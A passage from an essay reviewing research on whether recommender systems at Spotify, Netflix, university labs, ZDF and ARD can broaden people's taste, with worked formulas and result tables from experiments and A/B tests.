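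Even the better estimate is weak evidence of narrower taste. A podcast can have several category tags, and the researchers divided each play among them, so one play of a show tagged both comedy and music looks more varied than one play of a show tagged only comedy. The personal shelf may have offered shows with fewer tags. Also, for someone who has never tried podcasts, the first one adds variety whatever its category. When Holtz and colleagues included people who played nothing and scored their diversity as 0, the personal shelf raised average diversity.

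*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that adopting Spotify expanded the range of music people played and, after allowing for that expansion, made their listening less like other people's. This is compatible with Anderson and colleagues' results, because subscribers get a search box and tens of millions of songs as well as recommendations. The service as a whole can therefore broaden someone's listening even if its recommendations are narrower than what that person would look for.

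### From a first play to a habit

Two weeks is too short to tell whether anyone acquired a lasting interest in podcasts. Spotify has since begun to optimise for longer periods. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a system that judges a podcast recommendation by the listening it is likely to lead to over 60 days. It works because the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. A simplified version of the calculation is:

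value of a recommendation = expected listening now + chance of starting the show × extra listening later

Suppose a listener has a 10 per cent chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would then play it for another two hours over the next two months. The same listener has a 4 per cent chance of trying a history series, but would then play another ten hours of it over the same period. The expected listening after the first play is 0.2 hours for the interview show and 0.4 hours for the history series. A system trained on clicks would recommend the interview show, and the long-term system would recommend the history series.

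Maystre and colleagues predict only how the listener interacts with the recommended show. They don't try to measure how one recommendation affects everything the person does on Spotify for two months, which they compare to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifelong health. In one A/B test, the method increased the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81 per cent among the users it affected.

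Measuring a new show's results takes 60 days, and by then the show is no longer new. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, note that most research on long-term goals assumes there is already enough data to estimate them. Zhang and Baldwin-McDonald (2025), in a paper also called *Impatient Bandits*, describe a system that starts with a rough estimate of how much people will play a show over two months and revises it as early signals arrive. For instance, if most people who tried a show on Monday came back by Friday, the system could recommend it more widely within a week. In an A/B test, this worked better than relying on early signals alone or waiting for the full result.

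These methods partly address Knight's complaint that platforms judge recommendations over too short a period. They also come much closer to measuring discovery than clicks do, since a listener who returns to a show for two months has taken it up. But they measure a habit with one show, so a true-crime fan who adds a fourth true-crime series counts for as much as one who becomes absorbed in the history of the Ottoman Empire. A show that people warm to slowly would also have weak early signals, and the system could stop recommending it too soon unless its past data contained enough similar shows to learn from.

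### What counts as a new show

Spotify's GLIDE system can take an explicit instruction to recommend something new. It is a small language model, based on Meta's Llama 3.2, that D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues trained to produce codes for podcast episodes (*Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify*, 2026).

Each code has four parts, each with 256 possible values. The team derives it from the episode's title and description, so that similar episodes have similar codes. GLIDE receives the codes of what a person has recently played, a numerical summary of their longer-term taste, and an instruction in words to suggest something either familiar or unfamiliar. It writes out the codes of episodes to recommend. Since the codes don't depend on plays, GLIDE can recommend an episode as soon as it appears.

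The team calls a show habitual if the person has listened to it for at least 10 minutes in the past 28 days. All others are non-habitual, including shows the person used to follow and has dropped. An unfamiliar show is one the person has never played. Spotify's logs contain more returns to shows people had played before than first encounters, and a model trained on both together leaned towards the previously played shows, so the team added the separate instruction. They also gave extra weight to plays that began with a random or exploratory recommendation, and limited how often any popular episode could appear in the training data.

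During development, one version of GLIDE best predicted what people went on to play, but human evaluators and a language model acting as judge preferred another. The more accurate version did well by recommending popular episodes, which suited people's interests less. Frances McNamara, a product director at Spotify, writes in *How Spotify Designs Podcast Discovery at Scale* that the company wants smaller creators to have a real chance of reaching new listeners too. GLIDE still picks the most popular episode when several share a code, although such episodes are mostly near-duplicates or from the same show.

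For 21 days, D'Amico and colleagues added GLIDE's suggestions to the existing ones on the home screens of randomly chosen podcast listeners in English-speaking markets. Streams of non-habitual shows rose by 5.4 per cent per user, and streams of shows the person had never played rose by 14.3 per cent, or about one extra stream for every seven. Overall engagement and satisfaction did not fall.

The test supports a causal claim about those three weeks. D'Amico and colleagues don't report whether people kept listening to the new shows. They describe success with unfamiliar shows as "genuine expansion of user taste", but the model is instructed to find an episode that matches the user's interests. A football fan who plays a new football podcast counts as discovering a show, but their taste may not have changed.

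### Correcting the system in words

What people play can be a poor guide even to the tastes they already have. According to Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), listeners complained that their recommendations reflected music they had played to fall asleep, to entertain their children or to set the mood at a party. In February 2023 Spotify added a button that lets listeners reduce the weight the system gives a playlist.

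In March 2026 the company's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, announced a more ambitious tool called Taste Profile. As Spotify describes it, listeners can read an account of their own taste, such as a note that they are starting to explore 1990s alternative rock. They can influence their home page by saying where the account is wrong or asking for more or less of something. The Next Web (2026) reported that only paying subscribers would get the test version, beginning in New Zealand, with no date for other countries. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Spotify tests Taste Profile for Premium users in NZ*, the rollout was starting there in early April.

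This is close to what Brown proposed. It could also help the woman who wants to love opera, if the system kept acting on that stated wish even after she had skipped *Tosca* five times.

Spotify announced Taste Profile before listeners had used it, so the announcement contains no evidence of its effect, and the company seems to have published none since. Comparing people who use the tool with people who don't would provide little evidence, because anyone who takes the trouble to correct a streaming service is probably unusual. Spotify could instead invite everyone to make a request, act immediately on a random half of the requests, and wait six months before acting on the rest. Both groups would have asked for something, so any difference in what they sought out during those months would be due to the system's response.

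### Netflix with other recommenders

At Netflix, researchers have tried to work out how much viewing depends on personalised recommendations. This is difficult because a good recommender suggests things that people might have watched anyway. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used 35 days of viewing from early 2025 by about two million American subscribers, who had a choice of roughly 7,000 titles. Apart from a random element, their model of a viewer's choice is:

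appeal of a title = match with the viewer's current taste + a bonus if Netflix recommends it

The bonus depends on the title and on how prominently the home page displays it. Netflix's recommender includes some randomness, called exploration, so two people with very similar histories can see different titles. To estimate the bonus, the team treated these differences as random after controlling for the data the recommender had on each viewer.

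That is an assumption, so they checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix actually randomised the display. For five weeks, Netflix showed eight groups, each of about a million people, more of some kinds of title and fewer of others, such as more series and fewer films. The model predicted fairly well what people would watch instead, with a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual shifts.

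The team then used the model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. They measured engagement as the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, which rises when a few titles account for more of the viewing.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration |
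|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

A rise of 42.5 per cent in the index is equivalent to dividing all viewing equally among 30 per cent fewer titles. So on this measure Netflix's current system spreads viewing much more widely than a bestseller list would, and almost as widely as chance would. But the Gini coefficient, which reflects inequality across the whole catalogue, changed by only about 1 per cent or less in all three cases. The matrix factorisation was also a basic, untuned version, so a well-built older system might have done better.

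Netflix attributes about 80 per cent of viewing hours to its recommendations, yet in the model, replacing them with random ones would reduce engagement by only 16 per cent. Most people would evidently find something else to watch. Zielnicki and colleagues also compared how often a title is watched by people who are recommended it and by average viewers who aren't. About half of the difference arose because the first group was already more likely to watch the title. Another 42 per cent arose because these people respond more strongly than average to seeing it recommended, and only 7 per cent came from the effect of displaying a title to an average viewer.

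Moderately popular titles gained the most from such targeting. Hits appeal to almost everyone, and the most obscure titles may have too few potential viewers for the system to identify.

A second Netflix study confirms part of this with a randomised experiment. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) followed 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix made during the test. The team ranked titles by how often people played them, then split them into the top 5 per cent, the bottom half and the 45 per cent in between.

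With the improved system, the hits' share of plays fell and the middle group's rose, while the bottom half's hardly changed. The concentration index fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and by 1.2 per cent for plays. Subscribers' viewing hours rose by 0.37 per cent, and the number of different titles they watched rose by 1.2 per cent. They also watched more titles to the end or for a substantial time. The average title was slightly less likely to get a thumbs up, perhaps because people were playing things they would previously have passed over.

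The effects are small, but they come from only two months of routine engineering, and none of the updates tested was designed to help less popular titles. They are evidence against the fear that better prediction inevitably concentrates viewing on hits. Aridor and colleagues think the middle group gained because it had enough viewers for the system to learn from but was not yet reaching everyone who would like it. The bottom half generates too little data. This gives some support to a weaker version of Filk's argument, in which a work with few plays has a position in the embedding space, but an unreliable one.

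Popularity is a poor guide to how unfamiliar a work is, though. A moderately popular title could be a Korean drama or another dating show, and viewing can spread across more titles without anyone's taste broadening.

### Would it pay to broaden taste?

A company would have a strong reason to broaden people's taste if doing so kept them subscribing. Zielnicki and colleagues value diversity partly because of the link Anderson and colleagues found between diverse listening and staying subscribed. Holtz and colleagues warn that if the link is causal, personalisation could raise streams now and reduce revenue later. None of these studies shows that the link is causal. Spotify could test this by giving a random group broader recommendations for a year and counting cancellations, but as Anderson and colleagues point out, "diverse" can mean anything from a careful selection to random songs. A test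 in which people disliked random songs would not be evidence against a careful selection.

Even if broad listening does make subscribers less likely to cancel, companies have only a limited reason to encourage it. The gap in cancellation rates between narrow and broad listeners was 25 percentage points among the least active subscribers but 10 among very active ones. Broadening the taste of a subscriber who would renew anyway brings in no more money. Companies can also increase breadth without developing taste. A pop fan who adds easy-going country and disco will look like a broader listener but won't have learned to appreciate anything difficult.

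Spotify already has most of the data it would need to measure taste more directly. Its researchers could randomly assign listeners to two groups, recommend an unfamiliar genre to only one of them for a while, and then recommend it to neither. A year later, they could count how many people in each group were seeking out other works in that genre. If one listener in fifty had become a fan, that might be a considerable success, but a three-week test would probably have shown mainly that the other forty-nine skipped the recommendations.

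## Experiments that invite users to explore beyond their taste

Spotify and Netflix mostly infer what people want from what they play. A smaller line of research, mainly at universities, starts by asking people what they want. The researchers look for people willing to explore, then build a recommender meant to widen their taste. These experiments are tiny by Spotify's standards, but their results bear more directly on whether a recommender can help someone's taste grow.

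### Showing people what they may dislike

In 2016, Bart Knijnenburg, Saadhika Sivakumar and Daricia Wilkinson proposed "recommender systems for self-actualization", which would help people develop their own preferences. Besides the usual list of best matches, such a system shows works for which its predictions are uncertain and works it predicts the person will dislike. An ordinary recommender already calculates low scores but never displays the works that receive them. Work B in the first section, with a predicted score of 0.1, would go on the list of likely dislikes.

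The same software that recommends films to suit a user's taste would also produce the proposed list of films it predicts the user will dislike. That list hardly fits Filk's claim that every recommendation is an offer made to suit people's presumed taste.

It is unclear whether people would use such lists. *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization* (Wilkinson, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2017) and an extended abstract with the same title (2018) each describe a research plan, but neither offers evidence that the lists work. A person will presumably dislike most of the films on a list of expected dislikes, so users would need some patience.

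### A slider between a genre and a listener

Yu Liang and Martijn Willemsen, two researchers in the Netherlands, took a more cautious route and let people choose what to explore. They began in 2019 with *Personalized recommendations for music genre exploration*, which compared ways of introducing listeners to a genre they had picked. Their later tool offers thirteen genres, from blues to avant-garde, and builds a playlist from the chosen one. It describes every track by four features that Spotify supplies: energy, danceability, acousticness and valence (how cheerful the track sounds). It then scores each track in the genre by

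score = w × match with the listener's own favourites + (1 − w) × match with the genre's typical tracks

The listener uses a slider to set w, the weight given to their own favourites over tracks typical of the genre. Suppose a listener who loves loud rock is exploring classical music. A stormy orchestral piece matches the listener's favourites at 0.9 and typical classical tracks at 0.2, while a quiet string quartet scores 0.3 and 0.9. The orchestral piece ranks higher when w is 0.8 (0.76 to 0.42), and the quartet ranks higher when w is 0.2 (0.78 to 0.34).

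Liang and Willemsen also tested nudges, which influence people's choices by changing how a system presents the options, without removing any of them. In a single-session study in 2021, people chose genres further from their taste when those genres came first in the list. They also tended to leave the slider near its default position. The order of the list had less effect on listeners with more musical experience.

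In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) followed people for six weeks, because one session can't show whether taste changes. Everyone chose a genre from a list that put those furthest from their taste at the top, and classical music was the most popular choice. A random half then received a first playlist close to their own taste (w = 0.8), and the others received one typical of the genre (w = 0.2). From the second session they could move the slider, and a random half could also see the positions of their earlier playlists. Of the 338 people who completed the first two sessions, 251 completed all four.

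The nudges soon wore off. The two starting points were 0.6 apart, but the groups' slider settings differed by only about 0.08 in the second session, and that difference later faded. Seeing earlier positions had little effect. People tried various settings and ended up at around 0.6 on average. For the rock fan, that setting would still rank the orchestral piece above the quartet, by 0.62 to 0.54.

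The type of first playlist mattered most to people who had chosen a distant genre, who found the typical playlist more helpful and satisfying than the personalised one. Perhaps the tracks closest to their taste were poor examples of the genre. If so, a recommender that always picks the tracks closest to a user's taste can spoil an introduction to a genre by leaving out what is new about it.

### Did listening change?

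At the end of the experiment, Liang and Willemsen compared each person's most-played tracks on Spotify with those from six weeks before. On average, the tracks had moved 0.034 closer to the chosen genre, a statistically clear but very small shift. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, as it does in Spotify's data, that is like a listener's typical track becoming about three points more acoustic on a scale of 100.

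The shift may also not be a change of taste. The researchers had saved the playlists to people's Spotify accounts and asked them to listen, so anyone who did as asked would have moved towards the genre even without coming to like it. This explanation fits the finding that daily Spotify users moved less, probably because the playlists made up a smaller part of their listening. The study had no control group without the tool, and Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that something else may have caused the shift.

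The comparison between the two starting playlists is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to them. Those who started with the typical playlist moved further towards the genre. However, the playlist itself could still explain the difference, because its tracks were closer to the genre's average. The study would have been much more informative if the researchers had removed the playlists after six weeks and checked again in the autumn.

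### Reaching a genre in small steps

The closest successor, *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025), tests whether people should enter a new genre all at once or gradually, using data from the music-video service XITE. Participants named twenty songs they liked and a genre they wanted to explore, then received six batches of twenty songs within two weeks. One group heard the new genre from the start, while two others approached it through chains of similar songs that began near their own taste.

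In one of these groups, the system also learned which chains suited the listener. It starts with no opinion about any chain and updates its estimate after each response:

estimated appeal = (1 + likes) / (2 + likes + dislikes)

An untried chain has an estimate of 0.5, and one with three likes and a dislike has an estimate of 4/6, or 0.67. Each response also counts partly towards chains with similar songs, which saves time when a listener will rate only 120 songs. The system explores by sometimes following chains with lower estimates, especially those with little feedback.

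| | Straight to the genre | Small steps | Small steps with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Songs liked, out of 120 | 14 | 42 | 48 |
| Share of songs in the new genre liked | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Final liking for the genre, out of 7 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

The first row of results unfairly favours small steps, since those groups heard many songs close to what they already liked. The last row is more interesting because liking for the genre rose steadily in the groups that took small steps but fell in the group that heard only the new genre. Knight's model assumes that early exposure builds appreciation. It evidently didn't for the six people in that group, unless 120 songs in a fortnight took them past the peak of the curve and bored them.

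Six people are far too few to decide that. Some participants were employees of a music-video platform, and nine of the thirty who started dropped out. The difference between the two groups that took small steps was not statistically significant. The result doesn't contradict Liang and Willemsen's finding about distant genres, because both of Liang and Willemsen's playlists stayed inside the genre, whereas Nonnemaker and colleagues started outside it. A good introduction might approach a genre gradually and then present its most typical music.

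### Broader film recommendations on MovieLens

All these listeners chose what to explore. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, instead offered general variety to people using the film site MovieLens as they normally would. In interviews beforehand, 12 of 16 users said they had felt pigeonholed by recommendations, but six of the ten who gave a clear opinion about this were neutral.

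The field experiment covered 1,859 active users for six weeks in late 2022, with logs for another three months. The team sorted all the site's films into 24 clusters. One group got a new row on the home page with personalised picks from every cluster. Another got a similar row and a slider with five levels of diversity, and a third saw no change. The team also divided users by whether their past ratings were varied or narrow.

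Few people used the slider much. Users with varied taste moved it 0.93 times on average during the six weeks, and those with narrow taste 0.67 times, so at least a third of the narrow-taste users never moved it. Yet narrow-taste users who had the slider visited more often, about 8.3 times a month compared with 5.7 in the unchanged group, and the difference lasted after the slider was removed. The results were worse for users with varied taste. Those with the slider added 0.69 films per visit to their wish lists, compared with 1.03 in the unchanged group. In a survey, people were more satisfied with the ready-made row than with the slider.

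Some of these differences are probably noise. Seven measures, two kinds of user, two periods and three versions of the site give 84 comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance. Sun and colleagues report eight. The increase in visits is the most convincing, since it accounts for three of the eight and has the strongest statistical support. But Sun and colleagues report no significant effect on the variety of films that people went on to rate. More visits would be good for a company, but they are weak evidence that anyone's taste broadened.

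### Exploration on demand and Tasteply

Two more recent systems also give users control, but there is much less evidence from users about them. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) describes a film recommender that, on request, fills up to two-thirds of a list from clusters the person has rarely visited. Bianchi created 300 simulated users from real MovieLens histories and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, choose between lists with and without exploration. In the best-known result, 72.7 per cent of simulated users with long histories preferred exploration.

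This figure comes from one of four settings, with five recommendations and a history of fifty films. In the others, the language model chose the list with exploration 60.8, 48.3 and 37.7 per cent of the time, which brings the average to about 55 per cent. Bianchi also checked how often the lists included at least one film that the real person had gone on to rate highly. An ordinary recommender's lists did so for 65 to 80 per cent of users, and those from Bianchi's system for 1 to 3 per cent, with or without exploration. The language model was therefore choosing between two poor predictions. It was asked which list better matched its tastes and held more films it would actually watch, which has little to do with acquiring a taste. Bianchi says the test is no substitute for real users and suggests adding exploration to a more accurate recommender.

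*Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) shows a user's interests as points on a map. Moving the cursor between two points mixes those interests in a feed from the social network Bluesky, and a slider sets how strongly the user's general taste affects the result. Choi and Lee tested the system with only five people, all human-computer interaction researchers, for fifteen minutes each. One participant liked being able to let a niche interest appear only now and then. Another could hardly tell nearby positions apart.

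The session was too short to reveal a change of taste, and Choi and Lee don't claim one. A deeper limit is that the design builds its map from posts the person has already liked, so a taste they don't have yet isn't on it. But one participant usefully suggested that a click should update only the interests active at that moment. On a music service, evenings spent trying opera would then not change the recommendations for a dinner party.

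### Introductions, and partners who disagree

Other recent experiments change what comes with the recommendation. In *Let Me Introduce You* (2026), Binst, Maes and colleagues, including Willemsen, tested introductions to songs outside people's usual taste. Being absorbed in a story best predicted new interest. Learning about the artist or the song's social background had a weaker effect, but the paper notes that such learning is easier to bring about. Radio presenters have long used both stories and background information to introduce songs.

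Moribe and Ushiama (2026), in *Beyond Serendipity*, had 14 people swap songs with an AI chat partner and build a playlist that both sides accepted. Each person tried a partner with tastes near their own, one with distant tastes, and one with no tastes of its own. When participants rated how far each exchange had expanded their interests, the near partner averaged 5.2, the distant one 4.6, and the one without tastes 4.4. The difference between the near partner and the one without tastes was barely significant on a one-sided test. Some participants complained that the partner without tastes accepted everything, which fits the earlier point that a seminar works partly because other people are in the room. However, Triglia, Gravino and colleagues (2025), in *Come Together*, found that a chat agent made choosing music more enjoyable without significantly increasing the number of unfamiliar songs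 people chose.

These results are hard to combine because researchers ask different questions. *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) compares seven earlier questionnaires and concludes that they measure different experiences under the name of serendipity. A common one asks only whether recommendations were new to the user, so a dull surprise scores as well as a welcome one. *RecField* (2026) tested a tool for arranging films on a map. Adding recommendations made no significant difference to how serendipitous the tool seemed overall, but people then rated their favourite films higher for broadening their preferences. Binst and Smets have developed a shared questionnaire and used 27 interviews to check that people understood it. This should make results easier to combine, though people's sense that their taste has broadened may still differ from what they play next year.

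### What a stated aim adds, and for whom

Unlike most commercial recommenders, these systems use what people say they want to explore as well as how they behave. If the woman who wants to love opera used Nonnemaker and colleagues' system, it would keep guiding her towards opera, and her dislikes would change only the music it recommended along the way. The system would still learn from her behaviour, but it would not have to infer her goal from that alone. Choosing the genre herself would also give her some protection against manipulation. Nonnemaker and colleagues warn that this protection disappears if a platform picks the genre, because the platform could then use the same method to lead people towards sponsored music.

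Most of the evidence comes from people who were willing to explore. Liang and Willemsen recruited participants by asking who would be interested in a four-session study, paid them £1 a session, and told them to pick a genre they were curious about. Such volunteers are the right people for testing a service that helps on request, but not for predicting what would happen if a streaming company broadened everyone's recommendations. As Binst and Smets point out, more varied films broaden taste only if the viewer is open to something new. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024) offer some evidence that openness can grow. They sent 110 people varied electronic music every day for twelve weeks, and the listeners became more open to a genre that most had not particularly known or liked, though anyone who agrees to twelve weeks of daily recommendations is fairly open already.

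Follow-up is usually too short to show whether people have developed a lasting taste or are just being cooperative. Most of these studies took their final measurements while people were still using the tool, or just after. *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations* (2020) has a better follow-up design. The researchers suggested new songs through Spotify for six weeks, then asked people a month after the experiment ended whether they had gone back to any of them.

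The neglected MovieLens slider suggests that a service shouldn't rely on people adjusting controls. Asking them once and acting on the answer for months would take less effort on their part. People may also use such controls to narrow their recommendations. Hypebot's *Spotify's New Taste Profile* raises this worry about Spotify's editable profile, where a listener could filter out the chance discoveries that lead to new favourites.

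The hardest limit is that people can't ask for what they don't know. This matters less for Callard's aspirants, who can pick "classical" from a list of thirteen genres without knowing what they will come to love in it. But someone who has never heard of Javanese gamelan can't pick it, and it isn't on the list. A system therefore needs to suggest directions as well as follow them, for example with Knijnenburg's list of works for which its predictions are uncertain. One of Moribe and Ushiama's participants rated the partner with distant tastes 7, the one with similar tastes 5 and the one without tastes 1. The distant partner had recommended songs from culturally remote genres, which moved this listener deeply.

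## Recommenders built for a public mandate at ARD, ZDF and the BBC

Public broadcasters have a large audience and a legal duty to serve it. The streaming service of ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster, reaches about 2.7 million people a day, whereas university researchers who build a recommender to widen people's taste have few users. German households pay a monthly fee for public broadcasting whether they watch it or not, so ARD loses no subscription when a viewer dislikes a recommendation. It should therefore find it easier to suggest unfamiliar work than Netflix, which, like Spotify, needs to keep its users paying.

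### ZDF's measures of public value

The law requires ZDF, Germany's other big television broadcaster, to provide education, information, advice, entertainment and, in particular, culture. In *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* (2022), ZDF's recommender team concedes that there is no easy way to measure these values directly, so it translates them into what it calls public value metrics.

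It began in 2019 with four things it could count: watch time, reach, diversity and coverage of the catalogue. By the time of Grün (2023), in *Personalization@ZDF*, a presentation by a member of the team, the public value metrics were these:

| Metric | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the catalogue does the system recommend? |
| Novelty | How often does it recommend niche programmes? |
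| Diversity | How varied are the recommended programmes? |
| Serendipity | How often does it recommend something outside a viewer's known interests? |

These measures can move in different directions. If ZDF recommended a different obscure crime series to every crime fan, coverage and novelty would rise, but each fan would still see only crime series. If it recommended the same famous opera to every crime fan, serendipity would rise, but coverage would hardly change. ZDF's definition of serendipity also doesn't require anyone to enjoy the surprise, so an opera that every crime fan ignores still counts as serendipitous.

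Automatic recommendations account for half of the viewing that begins on ZDF's start page. Grün reports that with these recommendations, the audience as a whole watched many times more different programmes, including more niche ones. This is good for the makers of niche programmes, but some increase was almost inevitable, because a hand-picked page that is the same for everyone has room for only so many titles. The increase is in aggregate diversity, the range of programmes watched across the whole audience, and not in the range each person watched.

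More surprisingly, Grün also reports that "mechanical diversity", which means adding randomness or forcing different kinds of programme into a list, helped the business figures. If so, ZDF could make its lists more varied without losing viewers, at least up to a point. Grün states this briefly and gives no numbers, so it is unclear how much variety the team added and how much it helped.

The ZDF team was also unsure whether the scores engineers use to compare models on past data predict business results such as clicks and viewing time, and it looked to A/B tests for an answer. Those tests can settle this because ZDF can count clicks, but they can't show whether clicks, or even coverage and diversity, are a good guide to education or culture, because there is no agreed measure of either.

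ZDF has built some of its public aims into its recommender. The team tried the slot-machine method of exploration on a row of newly available programmes that editors used to fill by hand, partly to improve the public value metrics. It used a similar method to choose some of the large pictures at the top of the start page for different groups of users, and these places then showed about 150 different programmes a day. The team also publishes descriptions of its algorithms and their weaknesses, so outsiders can at least see what ZDF is trying to measure, which is more than most commercial services allow.

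### Asking viewers whether they learned anything

ZDF has a second measuring system, the "ZDF-Compass", which covers the whole broadcaster. Riemann (2025), in *A Compass to Navigate the Audience?*, studied it through documents and seven interviews held in early 2024, while ZDF was still developing the system. The Compass has four levels: how much people use ZDF, how good the programmes are, what effect they have, and whether people accept paying for them.

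The third level comes closer to measuring Bildung than any of the data a recommender logs. Its survey questions on education cover whether ZDF's programmes helped people to understand connections, see things from other people's perspectives, or think further about a topic. Those on culture include whether programmes portray cultural life, address values and beliefs, and prompt conversations about things that matter to the viewer.

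These are much better questions than whether someone pressed play, but they depend on viewers' own judgement. Some of the experts Riemann consulted doubted that individuals can always judge quality or social effects. A difficult film may also do badly in a survey the next morning but matter a great deal to a viewer two years later. ARD relies more on expert analysis of the programmes themselves, which avoids the problem of self-report but can't show how a programme affected the people who watched it.

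ZDF's managers chose watch time and reach as the main measures of use, and Riemann found no clear rule for weighing them against quality or effect. In a trial with individual programmes, each editorial team was to choose a main purpose, such as informing or conveying culture, and suitable measures of use. The trial left out the quality level, partly for simplicity. The producer of a culture programme that teaches people a lot but loses viewers would still not know whether ZDF considered it a success.

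The Compass evaluates the broadcaster and its programmes. Riemann describes no link between the survey answers and the recommender, which continues to learn from what people watch.

### ARD's test of three recommenders

Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) give far more detail about a test at ARD in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*. They compared three methods that learn from viewing: matrix factorisation, the method from the first section; a neural network that learns to reconstruct a person's viewing history from an incomplete version; and item-based nearest neighbours, a very simple method that is decades old.

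The nearest-neighbour method looks for programmes with overlapping audiences and recommends those closest to what a viewer has already watched. Leaving out a weighting that ARD adds, the calculation is:

similarity = viewers in common ÷ √(viewers of one programme × viewers of the other)

Suppose 100 people watched a documentary about the Bauhaus. An architecture film also had 100 viewers, and 40 people watched both, so the similarity is 40 ÷ 100, or 0.4. A hit crime series had 10,000 viewers, including 90 of the 100 who watched the documentary, so its similarity is 90 ÷ 1,000, or 0.09. The architecture film scores much higher, although more of the documentary's viewers watched the crime series. The formula favours programmes with a shared audience over programmes with a large general audience.

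The neural network did best on past data. It scored 0.099 on a standard measure of accuracy that gives more credit for putting the right programmes near the top, against 0.095 for matrix factorisation and 0.094 for nearest neighbours. Hauck and colleagues then ran a two-week A/B test in spring 2025 with 109,318 registered users. Each of the three methods served 30 per cent of them, while 5 per cent got programmes from a list of highlights chosen by editors and 5 per cent got random programmes.

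| Recommendations from | Clicked | Average share of a programme played | Coverage | Diversity | Among the most popular 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |

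The nearest-neighbour method came first on both measures of engagement. Its lead in clicks over the other two personalised methods could be due to chance, but people played a larger share of what it recommended, a modest but statistically significant difference. It also covered more of the available programmes than the other two and relied less on popular programmes. ARD can train it in 14 minutes on an ordinary processor, while the neural network took almost four hours on a graphics processor.

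The method that did best with real viewers was one that engineers would have rejected based on tests with past data. One likely reason is that earlier recommendations had shaped that data. The result confirms ZDF's doubt about accuracy scores, at least for this service.

The result for public value is less clear. The nearest-neighbour method did best on coverage and popularity but had the lowest diversity of all five, though the personalised methods were close together. ARD measured diversity using the programmes' descriptions. It was the only one of the three public value metrics to measure variety within a list, so it is the most relevant to an individual viewer.

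Coverage needs careful interpretation, because a programme counts as covered once it has been recommended to a single user. As a check, the random group's figures suggest that about 44 per cent of the programmes ARD was prepared to recommend were already among the most popular 2 per cent. The other 56 per cent or so received only about 21 per cent of the nearest-neighbour method's recommendations, about 16 per cent of the neural network's and 2 per cent of the editors'. The nearest-neighbour method, the best of these, covered nearly four-fifths of the programmes, but nearly four-fifths of its recommendations were for programmes in the most popular 2 per cent.

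The comparison was hardly fair to editors. Their list stayed the same for two weeks, and each user saw a random part of it, whereas ARD retrained the other methods every two days. The test shows that a fixed list of popular programmes is a poor substitute for personal recommendations, but not what an editor could do by updating the page daily or by deliberately choosing good programmes that few people had seen.

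### Do editors look after culture better?

In *Let Me Entertain You*, de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues (2025) used 2022 data from the streaming service of a large German public broadcaster to test the common belief that editors protect culture and algorithms push entertainment. They sorted the service's videos into four of the categories in the broadcasters' legal remit, then compared what was available with what editors recommended to everyone, what an algorithm recommended to individuals, and what people clicked on.

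| Share of | Education | Information | Culture | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available videos | 24% | 42% | 16% | 18% |
| Available running time | 27% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Editors' recommendations | 16% | 6% | 8% | 69% |
| Algorithm's recommendations | 43% | 3% | 6% | 47% |
| Clicks on editors' recommendations | 11% | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| Clicks on algorithm's recommendations | 38% | under 1% | 8% | 54% |
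| Clicks after a search | 9% | 6% | 18% | 66% |

The editors devoted more than two-thirds of their recommendations to entertainment. The algorithm also recommended a lot of entertainment, but almost as much education. Both gave culture less than half its share of the running time. The editors recommended it slightly more than the algorithm did, which is weak support for the belief that editors protect culture.

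Culture made up 8 per cent of the editors' recommendations but only 4 per cent of the resulting clicks. With the algorithm, it made up 6 per cent of recommendations and 8 per cent of clicks. A concert recording on everybody's start page mostly reaches people who don't want it, whereas the algorithm can show it to those who might. However, de Zoeten and colleagues report shares, not total clicks, so the editors' recommendations may still have led to more viewing of culture overall.

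If the algorithm found people who already watched concerts, it helped them find another. An editor who shows everybody a concert will lose most viewers but may gain a few who had never considered watching one. The shares don't separate new concert viewers from existing ones, which is the distinction that matters for the growth of taste.

Culture did best when people searched. De Zoeten and colleagues take this as a sign that both kinds of recommendation underserve culture, so people have to look for it themselves. That is plausible, but people may also search for culture because they already know what they want, such as a concert they missed on television the night before.

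### Whose bias is it?

De Zoeten and colleagues also conclude that the recommenders introduce more bias than the viewers do. They call a recommender unbiased if its recommendations have the same mix of categories as the catalogue, and viewers unbiased if their clicks have the same mix as the recommendations.

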